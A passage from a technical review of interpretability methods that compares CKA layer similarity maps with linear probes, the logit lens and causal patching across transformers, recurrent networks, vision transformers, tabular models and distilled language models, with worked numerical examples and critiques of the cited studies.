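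*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, combines seed baselines with probes. The study compares two-layer transformers with two kinds of gated recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, all of similar capacity. It uses five synthetic tasks covering modular arithmetic, formal languages and the retrieval of associated items. It averages the CKA maps for each pair of architectures over eight seeds and uses a normalized convergence index to summarize how similar the architectures are.

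On Dyck-2, the bracket language with two bracket types, the similarity index was 0.90 between LSTMs and GRUs but only 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks. The lower similarity could mean that the two families solve the task differently, or that the transformers did not learn the tasks as well, since the recurrent networks substantially outperformed them under the fixed training procedure. Matching the models for accuracy, for example by training the transformers longer, would separate these explanations.

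CKA between architectures also remained moderate when all the models performed near chance. According to the study, this similarity could reflect shared simple heuristics or the structure of the data, since such models have no correct solution in common.

Dividing by a seed baseline does not remove this shared part. Suppose CKA is 0.5 between two architectures and 0.9 between seeds, giving a ratio of 0.56. If untrained networks already reach 0.4 in both comparisons, training has added 0.1 between architectures and 0.5 between seeds, a ratio of 0.2. Measuring CKA on untrained networks would give an estimate of this floor, but subtracting it is only approximate because CKA values are not strictly additive.

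### Where the scores and the other evidence agreed

The table lists each study's similarity result beside its readouts, behaviour or analysis of dynamics. Some studies have two rows because their results support different conclusions.

| Study | What the similarity score suggested | What the readout or behaviour showed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, keys and queries | Wider models are more alike | Wider models agree less in their predictions on the generalization splits | No |
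| Friedman and colleagues, second MLP | Similarity follows the course of agreement on deep strings | Predictions diverge in a similar way over training | Yes, but the researchers found this component by comparing several |
| *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, Dyck-2 | LSTMs and GRUs are alike, and transformers differ from both | Recurrent networks perform better across the tasks | Consistent, but not evidence of different solutions |
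| *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, failed tasks | Architectures are moderately alike | All models perform near chance | No shared solution to detect |
| Lampinen and colleagues, 2024 | Networks with the same two hard variables can be less alike than networks with different variables | The networks compute their assigned variables accurately | No |
| Lampinen and colleagues, 2025 | A network with both variables resembles one with only the easy variable | The network computes both | Only for the easy variable |
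| Maheswaranathan and colleagues, trained networks | Networks differ by architecture and activation function | All solve the tasks, mostly with similar fixed points | Mostly no |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues, untrained networks | Trained ReLU networks are closer to untrained ones than to trained tanh networks | Only the trained networks perform the task | No |
| Schulz and colleagues | Starting with a subgrammar makes attention outputs more alike | Strings group by subgrammar, but only some small models have a lower loss | Partly |

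The disagreements go in both directions, so CKA can't usefully be treated as an upper or lower bound on functional similarity. However, most of these comparisons are between separate networks, and several use RSA or SVCCA instead of CKA. Comparing layers of one transformer, at the position where it gives its answer, is more relevant to a layer map.

### A factorial test for one transformer

The Dyck-2 task is suitable for such a comparison. A transformer is trained on strings of round and square brackets, then given prefixes with three parts: an unclosed "([" or "[(", a balanced filler string, and a complete pair, either "()" or "[]". The correct closing bracket then depends only on the order of the first two brackets.

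| Start | Final pair | Correct closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| ([ | | ] |
| ([ | [] | ] |
| [( | | ) |
| [( | [] | ) |

Let $a$ be the answer and $b$ the type of the final pair, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The last token directly reveals $b$, a nuisance variable, so the residual stream at that position contains $b$ from the start. Attention has to bring $a$ from earlier positions. Each of 1,000 equal-length fillers is used with all four combinations of $a$ and $b$, which gives 4,000 prefixes and leaves both variables uncorrelated with the filler. All prefixes have the same length, and the last token always has the same depth and position.

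The string must leave two brackets open, one of each type, so that the bracket counts are the same for both answers and only the order distinguishes them. If it began with just one open bracket, the answer could be determined from the surplus of opening over closing brackets of each type. A linear probe could then recover the answer from an attention head that averaged all the tokens and matched no brackets.

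The experiment has four steps:

1. **Check the behaviour.** Compare the logits for the two closing brackets in each of the four combinations. A model that merely repeats the last closing bracket would be right half the time.
2. **Record one position.** Save the residual stream at the last token, before the first block and after every block, with one row per prefix.
3. **Compute the layer map with each variable fixed.** Calculate debiased CKA on all the rows, then separately for each value of $b$, and finally for each value of $a$.
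4. **Probe every layer for both variables.** Fit linear probes for $a$ and $b$ on 800 fillers and test them on the other 200.

The expected results follow from the formulas already given. Suppose the stream entering a block contains $3b$ in one direction and filler with a total variance of 1, spread equally over 20 other directions. One possible block adds $a$ in an unused direction, as in the three-sign example. Another removes $b$ and adds nothing. The table gives probe accuracy and the CKA between the layers before and after the block.

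| | Block adds the answer | Block removes the nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, all rows | 0.994 | 0.02 |
| CKA, nuisance fixed | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| CKA, answer fixed | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Probe for the answer, before and after | chance, perfect | chance, chance |
| Probe for the nuisance, before and after | perfect, perfect | perfect, chance |

In an ordinary layer map, the first block would appear to do almost nothing and the second a great deal. Fixing the nuisance variable $b$ reverses this, because centering removes $b$ once it is constant. If $S$ is the sum of squared variances over all directions before the block, adding an answer with variance 1 gives a CKA of $\sqrt{S/(S+1)}$. $S$ is 81.05 on all rows and 0.05 with $b$ fixed.

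The filler still matters in this comparison. With ten times as much filler variance, CKA with the nuisance fixed would be 0.91 instead of 0.22. To avoid mistaking such a change for a difference in the answer, the researcher can average the activation vectors over fillers in each combination and calculate

$$\delta_a = \frac14\sum_{a,b} a\,\mu_{ab}, \qquad \delta_b = \frac14\sum_{a,b} b\,\mu_{ab}, \qquad \delta_{ab} = \frac14\sum_{a,b} ab\,\mu_{ab},$$

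where $\mu_{ab}$ is the average for one combination. The squared lengths of these vectors, divided by the layer's total variance, are the shares of the answer, the nuisance and their interaction. They correspond to the variance shares that Lampinen and colleagues measured, and can be plotted by depth beside the two probe curves.

Fixing the nuisance variable $b$ can hide the interaction $ab$. Within each value of $b$, a layer that encodes $ab$ differs at most in sign from one that encodes $a$, so CKA treats them as identical. Training a probe for $a$ on examples with $b = +1$ and testing it on examples with $b = -1$ can reveal the difference. The probe stays accurate if the layer encodes $a$ but gets every answer wrong if it encodes $ab$.

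An untrained copy of the transformer should go through the same analysis, because high probe accuracy alone does not show that training created a representation. In the experiment with binary inputs, a linear probe recovered the easy variable from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. Training with several seeds would show how much the results vary between solutions.

Finally, the researcher can add open brackets at the start until the depth exceeds anything in training. The models in the 2023 bracket study began to disagree at such depths. If accuracy falls, the researcher can fit the answer probe on familiar depths and test it on the new ones, layer by layer. If the probe fails from the first layer where it previously succeeded, that would suggest that attention no longer retrieves the right bracket in a usable form. If it still succeeds there, the problem would lie between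 that layer and the output.

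## Layer maps of pretrained transformers beside their readouts

Nobody chose the intermediate variables of a pretrained model, so researchers can't check its layer map against a known solution, but they can compare it with readouts from the same layers. Some readouts reuse the model's final-layer classifier, while others are fitted separately at each layer. The two kinds can produce different results for the same block of similar layers.

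### Blocks in fine-tuned language encoders

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three pretrained encoders, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, on twelve language tasks. They computed CKA between every pair of layers, using the CLS token's vectors on each task's validation examples. Each task's classifier takes the final CLS vector as input, so the layer map and the readout are based on the same token position.

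Before fine-tuning, ALBERT's layers became gradually less similar the further apart they were. After fine-tuning on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the map split into two blocks, roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14. Layers within a block were very similar to one another and unlike those in the other block. The later layers also did not resemble any layer of the original model. Almost all the RoBERTa and ALBERT models had such blocks, whatever the task. Most ELECTRA models did not, and in many tasks their later layers differed strongly even from their immediate neighbours.

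Phang and colleagues suspected that the later layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT added little. To test this, they skipped the top layers and fed an intermediate CLS vector straight into the output head. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, discarding the top four of 12 layers without retraining lowered accuracy from 96.1 to 95.5 percent, a small loss, although it means about 15 percent more errors. ELECTRA performed very badly after losing almost any number of layers. Retraining its head did not help much, and accuracy still dropped quickly with only one or two layers gone.

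The similarity score and the readout therefore singled out the same group of late layers in RoBERTa and ALBERT, and neither found such a group in most ELECTRA models. This is one of the better results for CKA, but it may have a simple cause. As with the BERT models tested on HANS, the task's answer may dominate the variance after fine-tuning. Suppose it accounts for 80 percent of the variance in two layers, and the rest is spread evenly over 20 directions that the layers do not share. CKA is then

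$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 20 \cdot 0.01^2} \approx 0.997.$$

The layers would form a bright block in the similarity map even if they shared only the answer, which the output head also extracts.

### Uniform maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The standard version adds a class token, whose final vector determines the predicted class. Also in 2021, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared the layer maps of vision transformers with those of ResNets. The ResNet maps had distinct stages, with low similarity between early and late layers. In the vision transformers, similarity was high almost everywhere, even between the lowest and highest layers.

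Raghu and colleagues traced the uniform similarity map of a vision transformer to the skip connections that form its residual stream, which produce high similarity scores by default. A uniform map therefore need not mean that the model does most of its computation in the early layers. When they trained models with no skip connections in one block, the map split into two groups of layers, one before that block and one after it. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4 percent.

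They also compared the length of the vector arriving through the skip connection with the length of the update added to it. In the first half of the network, the updates were shorter relative to that vector for the class token than for the patch tokens. In the second half, they were longer. The class token, which gives the answer, so receives its largest relative updates late. This is easy to miss in a map over all tokens because the class token is only one of many.

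The readout results also depended on which token was probed. Raghu and colleagues trained linear probes to recognize ImageNet classes from ten labelled images per class. In the standard model, probes on single patch tokens did poorly even in high layers. In a version that averages its tokens before classifying, a probe on a single top-layer token did about as well as one on all tokens pooled. In the standard model's final block, most patch tokens were most similar to the input patch at their own position, so they seem to have kept mainly local information, which may explain the poor probe results.

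No particular depth therefore stood out in the similarity map, while the probes showed a difference between tokens at the same depth. Probes also showed differences between models, which a map of one model cannot show. Probes on the middle layers of large vision transformers were up to 30 percentage points more accurate when the models were pretrained on the much larger JFT-300M image collection than when they were trained only on ImageNet.

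### Why similarity to the last layer predicts its classifier

An output head works on an earlier layer if that layer's vectors point in directions the head can decode. *Tracing Representation Progression* (ICLR 2025) applies this idea to individual inputs. It subtracts each layer's mean, measures the cosine between an input's vectors at layer $\ell$ and the last layer $L$, and applies the last layer's classifier to both.

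The argument rests on neural collapse, a pattern that many classifiers approach at the end of training. The last-layer vectors of all inputs in a class become nearly identical, the class averages spread out evenly, and the classifier's weight vector for each class points towards that class's average. For an input of class $k$, the last-layer vector $h_L$ then points in the same direction as the weight vector $w_k$. The logit that the last classifier gives to this class at an earlier layer is therefore

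$$w_k^\top h_\ell = \|w_k\|\,\|h_\ell\|\cos(h_\ell, h_L).$$

The logit is the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of the vectors. One theorem in the study assumes that training has made the layers move representations along the shortest path from input to output, and shows that similarity to the last layer then rises at every step. According to a second theorem, the predicted probability of the correct class then rises too. This would explain saturation events, in which the model's final prediction ranks first at an early layer and stays first in later layers.

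Inferring probability from a logit requires a further condition, because probability also depends on vector length and on the logits of the other classes. With ten classes and vectors of constant length, an input at one layer may have a cosine of 0.5 with the correct class and about −0.06 with each of the others, so the classifier gets it right. At the next layer, the cosine with the correct class may rise to 0.6 while the cosine with one wrong class rises to 0.7, so the classifier gets it wrong. On new data, the last layer also makes mistakes, and similarity to it then predicts the same mistakes.

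In DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer, deeper layers had higher cosine similarity to the last layer, and the model's classifier was more accurate when applied to them. CKA followed a similar curve. This suggests that representations rotate little between these layers, since cosine similarity, unlike CKA, is sensitive to rotation.

The similarity scores and the readout agreed less about which layers were redundant. On CIFAR-10, the upper layers formed a plateau of high cosine similarity, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that some could be removed. But they also report that, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the last classifier's accuracy on the training images kept rising up to the final layer, even in a 12-layer model.

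The researchers then trained models with the shared classifier attached to every layer, giving later layers more weight in the loss. This raised both the similarity and the accuracy of earlier layers, and on CIFAR-10 the accuracy levelled off after about seven layers. Adding cosine similarity to the training objective improved similarity and accuracy only slightly.

On ImageNet, they let each image leave the network as soon as the classifier was confident enough:

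| Training | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.28% | most images use all layers |
| One classifier shared by all layers | 77.96% | 1.36 times |
| A separate classifier for each layer | 78.32% | 1.42 times |

Separate classifiers were only 0.36 percentage points better than a shared one, but both early-exit models were about two points worse than the ordinary model. A 1.36-fold speed-up means exiting at about layer 9 of 12 on average.

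These results transfer only partly to the logit lens. A language model has tens of thousands of output classes, and the same context can have many correct continuations, so we shouldn't expect its last-layer vectors to collapse into one point per word. Belrose and colleagues found lens failures in BLOOM and OPT, which show that the last layer's classifier can be a poor guide to earlier layers.

### A stable block in which probes still improve

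Tabular foundation models are transformers that receive a whole table, including the labels of some rows, and predict the missing labels without further training. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3, which passes one vector per row through 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. Using 272 classification datasets, they applied similarity scores, the model's own decoder and newly fitted probes to the same layers.

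Both linear CKA and cosine similarity showed a block of similar layers from about layer 9 to layer 17. The block broke up near the output, and the representations changed most in the last few layers. The table shows the change in probe accuracy, in percentage points, on 72 of the datasets, and the change in the number of principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance.

| Layers | Components | Linear probe | MLP probe |
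|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | +10.95 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| 9 to 17 | +0.95 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| 17 to 23 | −10.55 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

In TabPFN-3, the accuracy of newly fitted probes improved mostly in the early layers. It also improved modestly inside the stable block, where the MLP probe's gain per layer was about 60 percent of that in the early layers. In the last six layers, where CKA dropped most, probe accuracy hardly changed, and the small MLP gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

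The last layers may still do useful work that these probes miss. Linear probes fitted separately at each layer rose from 82.2 percent accuracy at layer 2 to 85.6 percent at layer 23. The model's own decoder rose from 80.4 to 87.4 percent, starting lower because early layers do not yet produce representations in the form it needs. Gong and colleagues also found that the gap between each row's similarity to its closest class average and its similarity to the second closest widened mainly near the output. This fits with late layers putting existing information into that form, which would change the geometry without making a new probe much more accurate.

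The later layers also affect some rows more than others, which averages over rows don't show. By layer 9, 72.2 percent of the predictions had reached their final class and no longer changed. Another 5.3 percent reached it at an intermediate depth and 5.8 percent only late, while the rest switched back and forth. Rows whose nearest neighbours included other classes gained more accuracy between layers 9 and 23 than clearly separated rows. A block can therefore have almost no effect on most inputs and still determine the predictions for difficult ones.

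The two similarity scores disagreed in some tabular models. In TabICL and its successor TabICLv2, CKA stayed high over much of the network while cosine similarity fell considerably between distant layers. Gong and colleagues interpret this as individual vectors changing direction while the relations between rows persist. Centering may explain part of the difference. They centered the activations for CKA but not for cosine similarity, so a shift common to all rows would lower only cosine similarity. In TabICL, the MLP probe's accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, again a change that was less visible in CKA.

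### Matching layers between models

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student model that started from copies of every other GPT-2 layer and was trained to reproduce GPT-2's predictions. They computed debiased CKA on 1,000 short stories, averaging over the tokens in each, and matched layers either by number or by relative depth.

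| Depth | Same layer number | Same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 |

Matching layers by number pairs the student's last layer with the middle of GPT-2, so the score of 0.314 mostly reflects a poor pairing of layers. Matching by relative depth is better here, but averaging over stories of 64 to 256 tokens can leave traces of story length in both models' averages, which would account for some of the remaining similarity.

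The logit lens singled out different layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka divided the student's next-token accuracy at each layer by GPT-2's accuracy at the matched layer:

| Student layer | GPT-2 layer | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.97 |

The accuracies were closest in the final pair, even though CKA was lowest in the late layers. The ratio between accuracies was largest in the second pair, where the student's prediction was about twice as accurate as GPT-2's. The CKA and accuracy results are compatible, because two models can be equally accurate with different internal geometry, and similar layers can differ in how close their representations are to an output.

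The study's text also says that the student does worse at every layer when layers are matched by number, with a ratio of up to 3.95 at layer 4. But by the study's definition, a ratio above 1 means that the student does better. The table supports this, since its ratios and accuracy differences together imply layer 4 accuracies of about 26 percent for the student and 7 percent for GPT-2. The same calculation gives the student lower accuracy at its last layer than at layer 4, which would be surprising because the last layer produces its actual predictions, so the individual accuracies need checking.

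Neither CKA nor the logit lens predicted which abilities would survive. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 preferred the correct name 94.8 percent of the time and the student 35.2 percent, which is worse than guessing. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the correct continuation is a later year, the student's accuracy was 87.3 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for GPT-2. A single similarity score per layer cannot show that one ability is gone and the other largely intact. Both measurements also used ordinary stories, in which such prompts are rare.

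Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student moved the year comparison from GPT-2's layer 9 to its own layer 4. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 has nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, with a mean correlation of 0.945. A simpler explanation is that the student inherited the head. The student began as a copy of alternate GPT-2 layers, and one list in the paper pairs its layer 4 with GPT-2's layer 9. If layer 4 started as a copy of layer 9, the head was there from the beginning, which would also explain why it has the same number.

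In models of different types, even layers at the same relative depth can have dissimilar representations. Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The vision transformer's top layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet.

The layers of different language models seem to match better. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared which texts were nearest neighbours in the layers of 24 open-weight models. The neighbours changed with depth within a model but were broadly similar at corresponding depths in different models. Similarity between the input texts alone is therefore a less likely explanation, because it would give every layer the same neighbours.

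Even when two models' layers share neighbours, a particular variable may not have the same linear form in both. Probe transfer can test this. A researcher fits a linear map from the first model's layer to the second's on unlabelled texts, then applies a probe trained on the second model to the first model's mapped activations. If that probe fails but a new probe trained on the first model succeeds, the variable is present in the first model but the map did not preserve it.

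### Where probes peak

A layer map cannot identify the best layer for a task. CKA is symmetric, so a low score between layers 5 and 9 does not show which of them makes the variable easier to read. Measures computed from a single layer could in principle do better. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested many of them against probes in *Reading Between the Layers*. They first located the best layer in each of 617 probe curves, covering 25 models and 13 datasets. The table shows the percentage of curves that peaked in each third of the model.

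| Token choice | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 61.1 | 9.7 | 29.2 |
| CLS token | 11.1 | 22.1 | 66.8 |
| Last token | 33.3 | 28.0 | 38.7 |
| Sentence-pair readout | 22.8 | 38.0 | 39.2 |

The contrast between averaging and the CLS token is partly unfair, because Batra and colleagues used averaging only for classification and the CLS token for all four types of task. Within classification alone, 23 percent of the curves for the CLS or last token peaked in the first third, compared with 61 percent for averaged tokens. The effect of pooling is still large, although the mix of models may also differ.

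The exact peak of an accuracy curve can also be misleading when the curve is flat. For GPT-style models on multiple-choice questions, fewer than half of the curves peaked in the first third of the layers, but all of them came within one percentage point of their best accuracy there.

They then tested whether they could use geometry to find the best layer without labels, across 383 combinations of encoder, dataset, pooling and probe. Effective rank measures how evenly a layer's singular values are spread. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Their own Stable Geometry Index combines several such measures with a preference for layers about 80 percent of the way up. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and the last column gives the gain over always using the final layer, in percentage points.

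| Method | Best layer found | Among the best three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 28.5 | 51.7 | +1.20 |
| Effective rank | 23.8 | 42.8 | +0.45 |
| Always the last layer | 23.5 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Participation ratio | 22.2 | 40.7 | −0.71 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 15.4 | 34.7 | −0.90 |
| Best layer according to the probe | 100 | 100 | +3.00 |

Most single measures did worse than taking the last layer. The combined index helped, but it missed the best layer more than 70 percent of the time. Some of its gain came from favoring a certain depth, since the gain fell from 1.20 to 0.73 points without that preference. Batra and colleagues compared variants of the formula on the same 383 combinations, so the reported gain may be somewhat overstated. The index still beat the last layer in a separate test with four larger models.

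These results show that knowing the shape of a representation is a weak substitute for testing whether a particular variable can be read from it, though they do not evaluate CKA directly.

### Same information, no computation, safe to remove

A block of similar layers is not enough to show that its layers hold the same information, that they compute nothing, or that the model can do without most of them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and none implies the others.

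To show that the layers in a block carry the same information, a researcher has to name the variables and fit a separate probe for each one at every layer. The probes should use the same tokens and inputs as the similarity score. Equal accuracy across the layers then supports the claim for those variables, but only for information that probes of that complexity can read. The TabPFN-3 block fails this test even for the class label, because probes were more accurate at its last layer than at its first. Applying one layer's probe unchanged to another layer is a stricter test, since it also requires the variable to be encoded in the same way. A probe can fail this stricter test even when the information is still present, because a rotation between the layers would be enough to break it.

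Equal probe accuracy is also not enough to show that a block does no computation. Predictions might switch back and forth, so that the block's layers correct some inputs and spoil as many others. The researcher therefore needs results for individual inputs, especially difficult ones, and for every token position that later layers may use. A block may also prepare a representation for the output head without making it more informative for a new probe, as the last layers of TabPFN-3 seem to do. Because the claim is about what the block's updates do, testing it also requires intervening on those updates.

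The direct way to test whether a model can do without certain layers is to remove them. Phang and colleagues did this in the middle of fine-tuned RoBERTa models as well as at the top. Skipping a single layer often made little difference, although skipping the first layer sometimes hurt performance badly. Skipping more than two consecutive middle layers hurt performance considerably on RTE and MNLI, while on the sentiment task SST-2, comparable damage began only at three or four. A model can therefore work without any one of several layers but fail when all of them are removed, and the number that can be safely removed depends on the task.

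In 84 of the 383 encoder tests, Batra and colleagues used their index to choose a layer in the first fifth of the network, where the probe scored on average 2.30 percentage points higher than at the last layer. They suggest discarding the remaining 80 percent of the layers in such cases. This may suit someone who needs only that probe, but anyone using the model for something else would lose most of it.

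Similar layers are not necessarily interchangeable. Gong and colleagues replaced the 24 layers of TabPFN-3 with repeated applications of a single layer and, in another test, shuffled or reversed their order. Both changes lowered average performance. Because these tests altered the whole stack, they don't show whether the model could do without some of layers 9 to 17. Testing that would require skipping layers only within that block and measuring the effect separately on easy and ambiguous rows.

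## Causal tests of similarity scores and readouts

So far, probes and the logit lens have been used to check similarity scores, but they can also be misleading about what a model does. A probe may recover a variable that no later layer uses, and the logit lens may miss a variable that later layers use. To test whether a model uses a variable, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

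### What probes and the logit lens can get wrong

Let the residual stream at the last token be $h = a\,v + b\,u$, where $a$ is the answer, $b$ is a nuisance variable, and $v$ and $u$ are two different directions. Both variables are $+1$ or $-1$. Let $w$ be the difference between the output layer's weight vectors for the two possible answers. Leaving out the final normalization, the logit lens prefers one answer to the other by

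$$w^\top h = a\,w^\top v + b\,w^\top u.$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, the answer $a$ does not affect the lens output, which depends at most on $b$. A linear probe for $a$ still works perfectly. A later MLP may read $a$ along $v$ and write it along $w$, or $v$ may have no effect on any later layer. The probe and the lens give the same results at this layer in both cases.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that linear probes could decode the layout of an addition problem in early layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, where the logit lens still ranked the correct next token far from first. These results are compatible because a layer can encode where the operands are without encoding their sum.

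Researchers can guard against some of these errors with standard controls. They can use Hewitt and Liang's random control labels, and they can train a probe on the token embeddings, before the first block, to measure how much they can already decode from the input. This baseline should include the embeddings of all the tokens, because an equals sign has the same embedding in every problem and so can't distinguish one problem from another.

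The usual safeguard for the logit lens is a learned lens such as the tuned lens, but it measures something different. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the plain logit lens to measure how close a state was to one that directly yields the answer, without anticipating later processing. None of these safeguards tests whether the model uses the information a readout recovers.

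### Intermediates that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this on a controlled task with an explicit formula. Their transformers receive a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 255 in base 16 is $15 \cdot 16 + 15$, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The formula suggests computing $B^D$ first, then dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder.

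The pair trained three ten-layer models on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were absent from training. The pair then used linear probes to predict each quantity in the formula. The table gives the fraction of variance explained ($R^2$), with the layers numbered from 0 to 9.

| Quantity | Regression on raw $N$, $B$ and $D$ | Best probe | Where the probe worked best |
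|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 0.25 | 1.00 | $D$ token, layer 0 |
| $N/B^D$ | 0.50 | 0.96 | $D$ token, layer 2 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | 0.50 | 0.96 | $D$ token, layer 2 |
| The answer | 0.33 | 0.94 | output position, layer 9 |

The $D$ token comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, so its representation can include information about both. The probes therefore suggest that the model evaluates the formula there and passes the result on. The raw-input regression shows that simple correlations with the three numbers are not enough to explain the probes' success.

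A second check, using untrained copies of the networks, was less reassuring. Probes for the intermediate quantities sometimes did nearly as well in these copies as in the trained networks. For the two quotients, training closed at most 33 percent of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score.

The way the probes were tested may explain part of this. Each network's probes used examples with only ten different bases, and the cross-validation split individual examples at random. The same base and digit position could therefore appear in both the training and test examples, so a probe could memorize the value of $B^D$ for each pair. Control labels that assign a random number to each pair could check for this. If a probe can also learn those numbers, its success with $B^D$ is weak evidence that the network represents $B^D$.

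Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the $D$ token. Blocking it in all layers lowered accuracy to 32 percent. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 percent, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35 percent. The output therefore relies mainly on information taken from this token in the early layers.

To find out what the output positions read from the $D$ token, the researchers replaced its keys and values (the vectors that an attention head matches and copies) with those from another prompt, for those positions only. If the other prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the models kept their original answer every time. If it differed only in $D$, they switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time.

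A quotient depends on all three inputs, so if the output used a quotient from the $D$ token, changing $N$ or $B$ there should also have changed answers. The output evidently gets only the digit position from this token, but the test counted only changed answers, so it could have missed a small contribution from the quotient.

A search for a small set of attention routes that could solve the task found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$, which meet at the output positions. With 20 percent of the candidate connections, the models still reached 93.4 percent accuracy. Darade and Thorat did not determine how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still compute a quotient there.

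The study did not measure CKA, but the quotient at the $D$ token would contribute to that token's Gram matrix whether or not it affected the output. A similarity score, like a probe, can therefore reflect variables that don't affect the output.

### One multiplication, three depths

Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, informally analyzed one kind of prompt, multiplications such as 7 × 24 = 168, in the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B. He found that a probe, patching and the logit lens pointed to different layers. He replaced the residual stream at the equals sign and the answer digits with activations for a different answer. Doing this at layer 20 rarely made the model give the new answer. The effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24, where the logit lens output had barely begun to change. A linear probe's confidence was about the same at layer 5 as at layer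 20.

Batson suspects that attention had spread information about the factors to later tokens well before the model did the multiplication. A linear probe cannot multiply, but it can use regularities, such as a product ending in 0 whenever one of its factors does. The logit lens's late response may mean that the answer was already present in another basis. On this interpretation, patching gives the best estimate of when the model had computed the answer.

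### Shared correctness and untrained models

Comparisons between models raise the same problem. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 instruction-tuned language models on 800 problems from four datasets, covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model, where it was right 66 percent of the time on average.

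Accuracy was 55 percent with permuted labels, but always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9 percent. The probe beat this higher baseline by only about three percentage points. The models' activation vectors also have different widths, and the method description doesn't explain how a probe trained on one model can be applied to another.

Next, Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on. In a test on the five problems that every model had solved, 1.5 percent of the answers changed. If the test covered all 14 models, this is one answer in 70. In a larger test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5 percent of the answers changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

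The conclusion is plausible, but it is little evidence of whether the models reason alike, because the correctness of an answer is not a step in finding it. A probe could predict correctness from the dataset or the difficulty of the problem. Such a probe would transfer between models because they struggle with many of the same problems.

Removing a probe's direction can also leave much of a variable behind. Suppose a layer has the features $(a + 2b,\; b)$. The weights $(1, -2)$ recover $a$ exactly, and removing that direction leaves

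$$(0.8a + 2b,\; 0.4a + b).$$

A later layer that reads the first feature still receives 80 percent of the original contribution of $a$. Low flip rates are therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a variable. Removing random directions would provide a baseline. Replacing the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from another input would test whether the output changes accordingly.

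In the same study, untrained models were more similar to each other (average CKA 0.864) than trained models were (0.612). Untrained models were also more similar when compared by nearest neighbours. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture and that training makes models less similar.

As with the random ResNets that Cui and colleagues compared, a high CKA here need not reflect anything the models learned. It is less clear that training makes models diverge at every depth, because the paper also reports that trained models have a CKA of 0.875 in the layers before a correctness probe first beats chance and 0.274 in the later ones. If 0.612 is an average over all depths, training may have left the similarity between early layers almost unchanged and reduced it only near the output.

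The mix of problems could account for some of the similarity between untrained models. The four datasets have different formats, and even random weights would probably give problems in the same format similar vectors. Suppose the formats are equally far apart and account for half of the variance in each of two models, while the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions that the models do not share. CKA is then

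$$\frac{3 \cdot (1/6)^2}{3 \cdot (1/6)^2 + 100 \cdot 0.005^2} \approx 0.97.$$

Repeating the untrained comparison within each dataset would remove this effect.

Usama and Chang attribute the reported CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer to the models' different vocabularies. A more likely cause is that every prompt ends with the same token, so centering leaves nothing to compare, as with the CLS token in mBERT. If so, the rise in CKA after the embedding layer is not evidence that the models learned to converge.

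### Where fine-tuning changes a model and where the task depends on it

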